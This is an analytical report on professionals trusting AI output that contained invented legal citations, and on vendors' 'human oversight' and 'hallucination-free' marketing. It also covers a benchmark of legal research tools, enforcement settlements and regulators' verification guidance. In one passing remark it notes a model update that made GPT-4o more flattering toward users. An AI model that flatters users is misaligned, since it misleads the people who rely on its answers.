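Lawyers are finding it harder to plead ignorance of AI's risks, and lawyers who know the risks still make these mistakes. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026) ordered a lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger to explain false citations in a brief he had revised with AI. According to Brinsa in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. He was leading a trial of the search tool Perplexity Enterprise and used it to help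 draft and condense the brief. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without checking the authorities himself.

His response after the other side pointed out the errors was arguably worse. The next day he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false accounts of what the cases said. It still cited a decision about the use of company money for personal benefit as authority for a general statement about fiduciaries' financial interests. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500. She did not penalize the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees before he filed the brief.

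People were involved in checking this brief, and the errors still reached the court. The lawyer knew who his two colleagues were and could have asked what they had checked, but a doctor who reads that experts reviewed an AI product can't identify those experts or ask them.

Some lawyers may not realize they are using AI. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court in London. According to the extract in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory. If the Guardian is right, the error appeared where people are used to finding links to real documents. Most participants in the Copilot interviews similarly thought they were using a search engine.

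### Why silence about human supervision is weak evidence

None of the 13 lawyers said that human feedback had reassured them or that they thought the vendor's staff had checked the output. Nor did the lawyer in *Farris*, and neither the court's order nor Brinsa's account mentions such a belief in the Delaware case. This counts against the strongest version of the wording view. If supervision claims were the main reason lawyers skip checks, someone would probably have mentioned them.

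It is much weaker evidence against the view that such claims sometimes contribute. Suppose one lawyer in five had believed that someone at the vendor checked the answers, and half of those lawyers would have said so. Each explanation would then have a 10% chance of mentioning the belief. The chance that none of 13 would mention it is:

0.9¹³ ≈ 25%

If a substantial minority of lawyers held the belief, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 13 explanations included it, even if every lawyer who held it would have said so. So the explanations can't rule out a belief that common, and they aren't a random sample.

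The courts also didn't ask the lawyers what they thought the vendor had done. The judges in *Farris* asked who wrote the briefs, whether the lawyer had used AI, how he checked the citations and whether he had used AI in the trial court. The Delaware judge asked who entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal received and why the correction kept the false claims. These are sensible questions for deciding whether a lawyer broke a rule, but a judge could also ask, "Did you believe that anyone had checked this output before you received it?"

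Lawyers also have reasons to choose one explanation over another. The technology site Ars Technica reviewed 23 cases in which courts sanctioned lawyers over AI errors. Many judges said that the easiest way to reduce a penalty was to immediately admit to using AI and show humility, according to the extract in beSpacific's *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*. In one case that Vaquill describes, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

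This encourages lawyers to say that they were careless or naive. A lawyer who had believed a vendor's brochure might not mention it, because blaming the brochure would sound like avoiding responsibility. Others might claim a belief they never held so that they look misled. These incentives could therefore hide a real effect of supervision claims or create the appearance of one.

Some explanations turn out to be false. A Colorado lawyer wrongly blamed a legal intern. In a case that Brinsa describes, a federal prosecutor told a court that invented quotations came from a draft filed by mistake, and did not disclose that he had used AI. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. Most of the other accounts may well be honest, but lawyers may not know months later why they trusted a citation.

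Records made at the time, such as logs of the cases a lawyer opened, are better evidence. They could also show how recently the lawyer had seen the vendor's claim about experts. Researchers would still need to combine the logs with interviews in which lawyers had nothing to lose, because a lawyer may skip a case for reasons unrelated to the vendor.

### Consulting and finance

In the best-known consulting case, Deloitte agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. The report examined a computer system that helps impose penalties on welfare recipients. It cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic at the University of Sydney noticed the problems after seeing a colleague credited with a book she hadn't written.

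Deloitte's corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, through Microsoft's Azure service. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Even if so, a reader of the first version couldn't have known which conclusions had real evidence behind them.

Deloitte's public statements did not explain why its staff trusted the references. The department's trust is easier to explain, because it had paid a professional firm for its judgement and so had good reason to assume that a person at Deloitte had checked the work. A client can believe this without any claim about human supervision, since review is part of what the client is paying for. AI errors that a consultant overlooks can therefore become more convincing when they reach the client, who sees a finished report under a respected name instead of a chatbot's answer.

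KPMG faced a similar embarrassment in June 2026. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) describes numerous hallucinations in the firm's report. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, warned that invented citations were becoming more common. The company benefits from that concern, but anyone can check whether a reference exists without its software.

Both errors were in published reports, which outsiders can read, but much of the work in finance is private. If an analyst accepts a wrong currency conversion and a colleague finds it the next day, they can correct the spreadsheet without telling anyone. If nobody finds it and the client loses money, the client may blame the market. Even someone who finds the mistake may not be able to tell whether it came from the AI, the analyst or the original data.

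When an audit firm or bank finds an error, it could save the AI's original output and ask the analyst which figures they had recalculated and why they had accepted the rest. It should do the same for a sample of correct outputs. Otherwise it might blame a habit, such as trusting figures that come with a citation, that is just as common when the output is correct.

### Why medical incidents are harder to trace

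A medical version of Charlotin's database would be much harder to build. Court filings are often public, opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for mistakes, and a search usually settles whether a cited case exists. Patient records are confidential, and nobody is paid to find fault with every prescription.

Harm is also difficult to attribute. Suppose that out of 100 patients like the 82-year-old on a blood thinner, two would have a stroke within a year on the correct dose, and three on a dose that is too low. If doctors wrongly reduced the dose for all 100, two of the three strokes would probably have happened anyway, so investigators looking at one stroke couldn't tell whether the reduced dose had caused it.

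Showing that a doctor's over-reliance on AI caused the harm would also require evidence that the AI recommended the lower dose, that the doctor saw the recommendation before deciding, and that the doctor would otherwise have chosen the correct dose. The patient's record may contain none of this. A doctor who looks up a dose on a phone might write down only the dose.

Surveys and reviews of drafts can find errors that never lead to a formal complaint, as they did at the Romanian hospital and in the California pilot of an AI scribe. But doctors could only report the errors they noticed, so the findings show that dangerous mistakes reach doctors, but not how many go on to reach patients.

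Omissions would be especially hard to trace, because they leave no invented reference for an investigator to find and the doctor's note may look perfectly normal. A hospital could look for such cases by saving the AI's answers alongside the decisions that followed and having pharmacists review a random sample. The review would also reveal errors that doctors had corrected, which incident registers normally leave out.

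### Which checks would have caught the errors

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) divides false legal citations into five broad categories, which differ in how hard they are to verify. An invented case is usually the easiest to detect. Hicks describes a free search tool, Citation Lookup, that takes the user to the cited case, so it's soon clear if the case doesn't exist. Checking whether a real case supports the argument requires reading it carefully. A real decision may also have been overturned, and to check that, a lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated the decision.

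In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that first made the problem widely known, two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked for copies, they submitted text that ChatGPT had also generated. Looking up the cases would have caught these errors, but it would have revealed nothing wrong with *Washington* and *Anthony* in *Farris*. The lawyer there needed to open each decision, search for the quotation and read what the court had decided.

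ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Searching published cases would not reveal this kind of error, so a lawyer would have to compare the passage with the trial record.

The timing of a check also matters. The Washington DC lawyer edited the brief with other software after adding the quotations, and the Delaware lawyer didn't recheck the citations after his colleagues reviewed them. Someone who checks a draft and then lets an AI tool revise it has to check it again.

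In the table below, "none mentioned" means that no supervision claim appears in the available accounts. The vendor may still have made one that the professional saw.

| Incident | AI tool | What the professional trusted | Supervision claim | Check that would have caught the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | ChatGPT | Cases found by ChatGPT, then copies it generated | None mentioned | Looking up each case in a court database |
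| *United States v. Farris*, 2026 | CoCounsel | An AI draft that he had edited for six hours; he gave no reason for trusting it | None mentioned | Finding each quotation in its source and reading the decision |
| *Leiske v. Kidd*, 2026 | Perplexity Enterprise | A citation check by a junior lawyer and a paralegal | None mentioned from the vendor | Reading the cited cases before filing the final version |
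| Louisiana filing described by 404 Media | Westlaw Precision, according to the lawyer | A Westlaw product as a means of verification | None mentioned | Looking up each case in the standalone Westlaw database |
| Washington DC brief described by 404 Media | Lexis's AI product, followed by two editing programs | Good past experience with the Lexis product | None mentioned; Lexis had warned users to check | Comparing the final text with each source |
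| Crown prosecutor's imaginary case, 2026 | AI response in an internet search, according to the Guardian | Apparently the search result | None mentioned | Looking up the case in a legal database |
| Deloitte's report for the Australian government, 2025 | GPT-4o | Not publicly explained | None mentioned | Looking up each reference and finding the quotation in the judgment |

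## How vendors describe human involvement

Vendors' product pages make many claims about human supervision, though professionals who get into trouble over AI answers rarely mention such claims. Most of the claims refer to people who edited the sources, helped train the model or tested the product. A hurried reader could take several of them to mean that someone checks each answer, but the terms of use leave that to the customer.

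### Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters has described the human role in CoCounsel, the product used in *Farris*, in several ways during 2026. In March, Thomson Reuters (2026) wrote that its attorney-editors and other experts "shape and fine-tune the AI". In April, Thomson Reuters (2026) used the phrase "developed and evaluated by practicing-attorney editors". Fine-tuning is a kind of training, and evaluation usually means testing on samples, so neither phrase means that an editor has checked the memo a lawyer has just received. But the April phrase comes straight after a sentence about the term sheets, contracts and strategy memos that CoCounsel produces, so someone skimming the paragraph could think the editors had evaluated those documents.

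The company also uses a trademarked term, "Fiduciary-Grade AI", which Ashraf and Colbert (2026) define by four features in *The Next Generation of CoCounsel Legal Is Here*. CoCounsel bases every output on verified content from the first step of its reasoning, links each citation to its source, shows its reasoning to the attorney reviewing the work, and never allows confidential data to be used to train other companies' models. A fiduciary must legally act in another person's interests, as a lawyer must for a client. None of the four features creates such a duty from the vendor to its users, although the name could suggest one. The third feature relies on the customer's own attorney to review the work.

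The word "verified" is the most likely to mislead here, because it describes the library CoCounsel searches rather than the answers it gives. According to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Opens Early Access to the Next Generation of CoCounsel Legal* (2026), Thomson Reuters contrasts starting from authoritative content with checking an answer against sources afterwards. But in *Farris*, which predates the new version, a brief that began as a CoCounsel draft misrepresented two real decisions.

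When the new version became generally available in August, Thomson Reuters (2026) described it as engineered to work "at the level of a senior associate". This could have an effect similar to that of a supervision claim, since partners often rely on an associate's research without repeating it. In the June announcement, a customer who is an innovation director at a large law firm says that lawyers using CoCounsel are "not wasting time second-guessing the results". He may have meant only that lawyers no longer wonder where an answer came from, and in the same quotation he praises the way they challenge the answers.

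The company's rules are much stricter than that remark. Thomson Reuters' *AI Usage Policy* (23 January 2026) forbids customers to use AI output to help provide legal, financial, medical or tax advice unless a licensed or qualified professional reviews it first. The company's undated article *Lessons learned from infamous ChatGPT lawyers*, which promotes "professional-grade AI", advises lawyers to look up every citation, statute and quotation the AI generates. It also mentions attorney-editors, who monitor changes in the law and keep the company's reference material up to date.

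Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026) allow the company to use prompts and outputs to evaluate whether its AI remains safe, ethical and effective. That would permit spot checks, though the terms don't specify whether people or programs do the evaluating. The company promises automated safeguards to keep confidential and identifying information out of the samples, so answers about sensitive client matters, where a lawyer might most want a second opinion, are among the least likely to be checked. The company also won't train generative models on customers' prompts or outputs without a separate written agreement, so a lawyer's corrections to CoCounsel may not improve it.

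*Thomson Reuters Rebuilt CoCounsel* (2026), from the legal news site Above the Law, urges lawyers to keep verifying outputs despite the new branding. It suggests that the company may be counting on the idea that nobody gets fired for buying from an industry leader. A firm may have good reasons to buy from a well-known vendor, but the purchase doesn't prove that a citation is real.

### LexisNexis

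LexisNexis makes one of the most explicit supervision claims. The US version of its page *Lexis+ with Protégé*, undated but from after February 2026, lists "expert human oversight" among the reasons to trust the product's legal work. According to the rest of that sentence, the company builds human expertise into its "design and improvement processes". The page also mentions more than 2,000 technologists, data scientists and subject experts who develop, fine-tune and validate its AI. A reader who stops at "oversight" could think some of those people oversee the answers. The international version of the page, also undated, has the heading "Responsible AI with Human Oversight", and the text below it refers to how the company develops its AI.

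The US page uses "verified" less carefully. In one place it says that citations "can be verified" with Shepard's, the company's citator, which gives the lawyer a way to check them. Elsewhere it says the AI draws on the customer's own documents, LexisNexis content and web sources, "so results are verified and traceable", which sounds as if someone has already checked the results.

The terms of use contradict the stronger reading. LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2026), effective 5 June, warn that AI systems may be inaccurate and make users responsible for verifying any information. The company accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of content from the public web, one of the three sources behind its "verified" results. It also excludes liability for losses caused by errors or omissions in its online services.

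### Clinical notes and tax advice

In medicine, the phrase "human in the loop" can be even harder to interpret. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. In August 2023, it announced that the software had produced over a million "autonomously written" summaries (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It also credited "human-in-the-loop supervision", among other methods, for a low rate of hallucinations. The announcement doesn't explain what the supervisors did. Both statements could be true if people corrected the system during development or read a sample of its summaries, but they would be hard to reconcile if a person had approved every summary.

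Pieces also quoted a hospital's chief medical officer, who saw clinicians' low rate of edits as further evidence of the summaries' quality. As with the AI scribe in California, a low rate could also mean that nobody read the summaries closely.

Wisedocs' *Building Trust in Medical Summary AI Outputs*, an undated page from a company that sells summaries of medical records, attributes trust to human-in-the-loop oversight rather than "the algorithm alone". Checking every summary is at least practical for this kind of product. A person might take hours to build a chronology from hundreds of pages, so a customer may be willing to wait for someone to check the AI's version. The buyer still needs to know whether the reviewer compares the summary with the original records or only reads it for obvious mistakes, because only the comparison is likely to reveal a missing diagnosis.

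Abridge, whose software drafts notes from consultations, makes a claim about accuracy instead. Its undated paper *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* is subtitled "Toward Hallucination-Free AI-Generated Clinical Notes". "Toward" makes this an aim, and the text refers to an opportunity to reduce errors to "near-elimination". A doctor who remembers only "hallucination-free" will think the notes are much more accurate than the paper supports.

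CoCounsel also has a version for tax professionals. In TechIntelPro's *Thomson Reuters CoCounsel Reaches 1 Million Users Globally* (2026), the chief executive of Thomson Reuters describes CoCounsel as "validated by domain experts" and built for moments when "being almost right is not good enough". The usage policy requires the accountant or another qualified professional to validate the tax treatment on the screen, but an accountant could read this description as a promise that an expert had already done so.

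A tax service can truthfully offer human review and still leave some answers unchecked. Suppose an accountant reviews every return before the service files it, but nobody reviews the answers its chatbot gives customers during the year. In March the chatbot wrongly tells a business owner that a new car is fully deductible, and the owner buys it. The accountant corrects the return the following January, but the owner has already spent the money.

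The table sets each phrase beside the kind of involvement it literally claims, a mistaken reading and the relevant warning.

| Phrase | Literal claim | What a hurried reader could infer | Warning or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shape and fine-tune the AI" (Thomson Reuters, March 2026) | Experts help train the system | Attorneys correct the answers | A qualified professional must review output before using it for advice |
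| "Developed and evaluated by practicing-attorney editors" (Thomson Reuters, April 2026) | Attorneys help build and test the product | Attorneys evaluated this memo | The same policy |
| "Verified, traceable legal authority" (Thomson Reuters, August 2026) | The sources are sound and the user can open them | Someone verified the answer | The same policy |
| "Expert human oversight" (LexisNexis, after February 2026) | People take part in design and improvement | An expert oversees each answer | Users are responsible for verifying information |
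| "Human-in-the-loop supervision" (Pieces Technologies, August 2023) | People have some unspecified role | A clinician approves each summary | A later settlement requires Pieces to disclose known limitations |
| "Validated by domain experts" (Thomson Reuters, in TechIntelPro, 2026) | Experts tested the product or its content | An expert validated this tax answer | A qualified professional must review output before using it for tax or financial advice |

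### A test of "hallucination-free" claims

Vendors have also made claims that outsiders can test without knowing how people were involved. In 2023 LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". In early 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said the company's Westlaw research tool reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" by retrieving real legal documents and giving them to the model before it wrote an answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims.

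The researchers registered their plan and 202 legal questions in advance, so they couldn't pick questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. The answers to another 70 depended on the place or date, for example because a court had overturned an earlier decision. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of the false-premise questions asked for a case showing that a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel.

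The team pasted each question into Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Another grader independently marked 48 answers and agreed with the original grades 85.4% of the time.

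This definition is much broader than the one behind LexisNexis's promise, which is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named and linked to a real case, but another judge wrote the opinion. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question would also be "hallucination-free" in this narrow sense.

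| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 | About half |

The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out refusals and answers without citations. Ask Practical Law AI searches only material created and maintained by more than 650 attorney-editors, the most thoroughly human-edited sources of the three, yet about half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Some of the questions may have fallen outside its small library, but this is still strong evidence that carefully editing the sources is not the same as checking the answer.

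Some of the difference between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw may come from length. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so Westlaw had more chances to get something wrong. If each word carried the same risk as in Lexis+ AI, the longer answers would raise the hallucination rate from 17% to:

1 − 0.83^(350/219) ≈ 26%

That would account for roughly half of the gap. Longer answers also take longer to check.

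All three tools hallucinated on a smaller share of the questions than GPT-4, the general-purpose model the researchers used for comparison. But the two Thomson Reuters tools also answered fewer questions, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 had no legal database to search and was told not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have encouraged it to guess. The researchers also deliberately tested known weak points, so the rates don't measure how often a lawyer would have encountered an error in ordinary work.

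These results apply to the products as they were between March and May 2024. Thomson Reuters responded that the test did not cover CoCounsel. The company said AI-Assisted Research was in development before it bought Casetext, CoCounsel's creator, and contained none of CoCounsel's technology (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters*, 2024). The 33% therefore can't be applied to CoCounsel, then or now. LexisNexis has since expanded and renamed Lexis+ AI, and underlying models have changed a great deal.

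Running the same 202 questions through the current products would show much more clearly how far they have improved. Outsiders may find this difficult because legal AI products have unusually restrictive terms of use. When Magesh and colleagues did their study, Thomson Reuters had not made the Westlaw tool generally available for research. LexisNexis's current terms prohibit automated access without written permission, so a researcher without permission would have to enter every question by hand. The vendors could run the test themselves and publish the graded answers, including the wrong ones.

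### The Pieces settlement in Texas

In 2024 the attorney general of Texas investigated Pieces over its accuracy claims. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 for its summaries, after announcing a limit of 1 in 1,000 the year before. The attorney general concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

Very low error rates are hard to demonstrate. If reviewers read a random sample of summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000 only if the sample is large enough that:

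(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This requires about 300,000 summaries. Reading them at one minute each would take 5,000 hours, and the result would still depend on the reviewers noticing every severe error. Pieces may have used a different method, but a hospital would need to know that method and the definition of "severe" to judge the claim.

The settlement largely addresses this problem. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that Pieces must define any accuracy measure it advertises, disclose how it calculates that measure, and tell customers about known limitations and risks. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*, Pieces also agreed to make sure hospital staff know how much to rely on its tools. The agreement lasts five years and includes no financial penalty.

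Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its hallucination rate was accurate. It objected to the attorney general's suggestion that its products might be unsafe, and said the agreement dealt only with how it reported that rate. If so, the agreement did not address the claim of "human-in-the-loop supervision", even though Pieces had given such supervision as one reason for the low error rate.

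### The order against DoNotPay

DoNotPay sold an online subscription that it promoted as "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired or retained attorneys to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features. The final order, described by the FTC (2025), requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

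Of these enforcement cases, DoNotPay's is the closest to being about expert evaluation. The FTC objected that the company had compared its product to a lawyer without testing the comparison. It did not accuse the company of inventing a reviewer. Attorneys could have tested the comparison by grading a sample of documents, without reading every document before a customer received it.

The order binds only DoNotPay, whose customers were mostly members of the public. Thomson Reuters does employ attorneys to evaluate CoCounsel, so its position is quite different. Still, a law firm that hears CoCounsel likened to a senior associate could reasonably ask for results from CoCounsel and some senior associates on the same tasks.

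### Securities cases about hidden workers

US securities regulators have brought several cases over "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. In two of them, the companies allegedly hid people's involvement.

According to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), the founder of the shopping app company Nate raised over $42 million after telling investors that AI completed purchases without human involvement. The government alleges, in the law firm Quinn Emanuel's summary, that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" because contractors in the Philippines and later Romania placed the orders. When a journalist questioned the automation claim, the founder allegedly said the company used "humans-in-the-loop" only for a few purposes, including training and unusual purchases. If the allegations are true, the phrase made the human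 role sound far smaller than it was.

The SEC found that Presto had misled investors about its speech recognition product, Presto Voice, by not disclosing that another company owned and operated the technology in all the units then in use, according to *SEC Enforcement Announces First “AI Washing” Case Against a Public Company* (2025). The supposedly automated system also needed significant human intervention, according to StoneTurn's *Next Generation Compliance*.

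These cases show that a company's incentives depend on its audience. Investors may prefer a product that needs few people, because it can grow cheaply. A doctor or lawyer may prefer one with many experts behind it. The announcement by Pieces could appeal to both, since the company called the summaries autonomous and also credited human supervision.

In the cases closest to professional finance, the SEC charged two investment advisers with making false and misleading statements in marketing materials about their use of AI, according to Weil's *Recent SEC and DOJ Enforcement Actions and Charges*. The charges concerned whether the advisers used AI as they had claimed, not whether a person had reviewed its advice.

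None of these cases involved a false promise that a person had checked each answer, though such a promise could still be unlawful. Regulators may not have come across one, since vendors can get much of the benefit from phrases that are literally true. A claim such as "developed with expert oversight" is also harder to challenge than an error rate, because almost any expert involvement would make it accurate.

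### The vendors' case

Vendors can fairly reply that they employ these experts and that readers benefit from knowing it. An attorney-editor who removes an outdated practice note prevents errors in every answer that would have used it. A doctor who finds a recurring mistake during testing may protect thousands of patients. Knowing about expert involvement also helps buyers choose between products. The test by Magesh and colleagues gives this argument only limited support. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate system they tested, though retrieval may have helped it more than the experts did. When the two Thomson Reuters tools gave answers, those answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

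Many vendors also tell users to check AI answers. LexisNexis' *Fact-checking AI*, an undated guide for UK lawyers, explains how to open each source, confirm that it supports the answer, find out how later courts treated it and check the citations again after drafting. These steps are better advice than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because they tell lawyers what to do. The guide also states that Lexis+ AI "does not remove the need for fact-checking". The lawyer in Washington DC who filed false quotations admitted ignoring a similar warning from Lexis.

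The products can make checking quicker too. Suppose finding a case and the relevant passage takes eight minutes with a general chatbot and three with a link to the right page. Checking 30 citations then takes an hour and a half instead of four hours, so a lawyer has much less reason to skip it. A newer feature, Thomson Reuters' Deep Research Verify, checks whether a cited authority supports a particular statement. A search for invented cases would miss a real case cited for a statement it doesn't support. But a program does this checking, and a lawyer who sees that a citation has passed "Verify" may not realise that no person has checked it.

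Even if all of a vendor's documents are honest, the warning may not reach the person who needs it. The LexisNexis terms are an agreement with a firm or other organisation, usually accepted by someone in management or purchasing. An associate who joins later may have seen the phrase "expert human oversight" on the product page but not read the clause that makes users responsible for verification.

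## What professional bodies and regulators tell users to check

Professional bodies and regulators hold the professional responsible for checking AI output, as vendors do in their terms of use. But someone who reads their guidance may still not know which parts of an answer to check, what to compare them with, or how much checking is enough. Courts give lawyers fairly precise instructions for the documents they file. Guidance for doctors and finance professionals is much less specific, and regulators wrote much of it for the companies that make or buy the software.

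### Lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. It interprets the ABA's model rules of conduct, which most US states have adopted in some form. Under the opinion, a lawyer who relies on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" may breach the duty of competence. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task.

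The ABA is more specific about documents that go to a court. It says lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including misstatements of law or fact, misleading arguments and missing decisions that the court has to follow. Opening every link in a draft wouldn't show whether the AI had left out a case.

For other work, the opinion sometimes allows lawyers to check less. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all after testing the tool on a smaller set and finding those summaries accurate. The ABA doesn't specify how large that set should be, but a small set can miss many errors. Suppose the lawyer checks 20 of 500 summaries at random and finds no errors. There would still be about a 5% chance of that result if 68 of the 500 were wrong. To rule out more than 25 wrong summaries with the same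 confidence, the lawyer would have to check 56 and find no errors. Even 25 may be too many if one missed clause could stop a merger.

The opinion also suggests that tools designed for legal work may need less verification, particularly if a lawyer's experience with the tool is a reasonable basis for relying on it. A National Law Review article objects that vendors constantly update their models, so last week's experience may not predict today's reliability. It calls the opinion inconsistent, because the ABA elsewhere describes generative AI as "a rapidly moving target". This is a good objection, and the update that made GPT-4o more flattering shows how suddenly a model can change. Relying on experience could also encourage the verification drift that Alimardani describes. But a lawyer who checked 200 of a tool's citations against their sources last month has useful evidence about its reliability,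 and would have more after repeating the check whenever the vendor announces an update.

The Sixth Circuit left less to lawyers' discretion in *Farris*, where a lawyer had filed false quotations from a CoCounsel draft. The judges warned about tools from trusted providers and told lawyers to check the accuracy of every citation they present to the court. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the ABA's position, because the ABA also expects lawyers to review citations in court filings, and this lawyer had no experience with CoCounsel that could have justified checking less. Still, a lawyer who remembers only that legal tools may need less verification could make the same mistake.

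The court's order to explain the errors is more practical than its general advice. The lawyer had to supply a copy of each cited authority from Westlaw or LexisNexis and discuss any discrepancies between those copies and his briefs. If he had done this before filing, he would have found all three false quotations. The judges also ruled that he had fallen short of his duty by relying on "staff" to supervise the AI's work instead of doing it himself or having another attorney do it. A firm in that court can't satisfy the duty by having just any employee look over the draft.

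The High Court of England and Wales gave similar instructions in June 2025, in its judgment on *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, two cases involving false citations. Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or go to court. The judges' list of such sources includes the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on AI research done by someone else.

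This guidance is unusually clear about what to check against, and it covers ordinary advice as well as court filings. But a lawyer could still misread it, because reputable legal publishers also sell AI assistants. The decision in a publisher's database is an authoritative source, but the assistant's description of it is not. The Louisiana lawyer who relied on Westlaw Precision described much the same confusion.

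### Doctors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) influences how doctors check AI mainly through its decisions about which products to regulate. Under US law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the agency explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as patient records and guidelines, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

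Under the fourth criterion, a product can escape regulation as a device partly because doctors are able to check it, but the vendor doesn't have to show that they do. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether their design lets professionals review the basis for a recommendation, but it sets no minimum for how many recommendations doctors must review or how many errors they must catch.

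The agency's advice to vendors is still very useful. The agency recommends that they identify the sources, describe how the software was developed and tested, and show the relevant facts about the patient, including missing data. For the 82-year-old on a blood thinner, an assistant that followed this advice would link to the current drug label and show how the patient's age, weight and kidney function compare with the label's three conditions. It would also flag a missing kidney test. The doctor could then see within seconds that age alone was not enough. Because the doctor could use this information to check this particular dose, it would help much more than knowing that physicians had trained the assistant.

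The recommendations are not binding, and vendors may use other methods that achieve the same result. A vendor might, for example, have a language model briefly explain the rule it applied. The doctor would be safer with the passage from the label, because a model that misreads the rule may also explain it wrongly.

The FDA considers automation bias when applying the fourth criterion. This bias includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt, as the breast-screening readers may have done when the AI failed to mark a cancer. The agency reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people don't have time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the criterion. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements for some software that predicts a patient's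 future risk of cardiovascular events. It would enforce them if the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

The law firm Covington points out in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The FDA's examples involve medical urgency, but doctors often lack time for ordinary reasons. A blood thinner dose can usually wait an hour, yet a doctor with a full waiting room may have no more time to read the label than one in an emergency department.

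The FDA also distinguishes between software that offers several options and software that gives a single answer. It generally regards single-answer software as directing the doctor's judgement, but makes an exception when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A doctor may find it hard to tell whether only one option is appropriate, since the software won't show the alternatives it rejected. But the small radiology experiment suggested that lists of options may be no safer.

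Medical bodies give doctors little advice on how to check AI answers. The American Medical Association's policy is that, with few exceptions, a qualified person who can override the AI should be involved in medical decisions. It also wants doctors to apply their judgement earlier in a patient's care as the potential for harm increases. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, wrote in 2024 that doctors are responsible for how they use AI and should be prepared to give an evidence-based reason for following its treatment suggestions.

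That last requirement works well for checking a single decision. "The assistant recommended it" would fail, while "the patient meets two of the three conditions on the label" would pass. It is less helpful for routine work, such as reviewing 20 AI-written notes at the end of the day, where the main danger may be a detail the AI left out.

### Finance professionals

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, applies the same rules to AI as to any other tool. Each firm must have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, lists practices that firms "may want to consider". These include human review of outputs, regular checks for errors, and records of prompts, outputs and the model version used.

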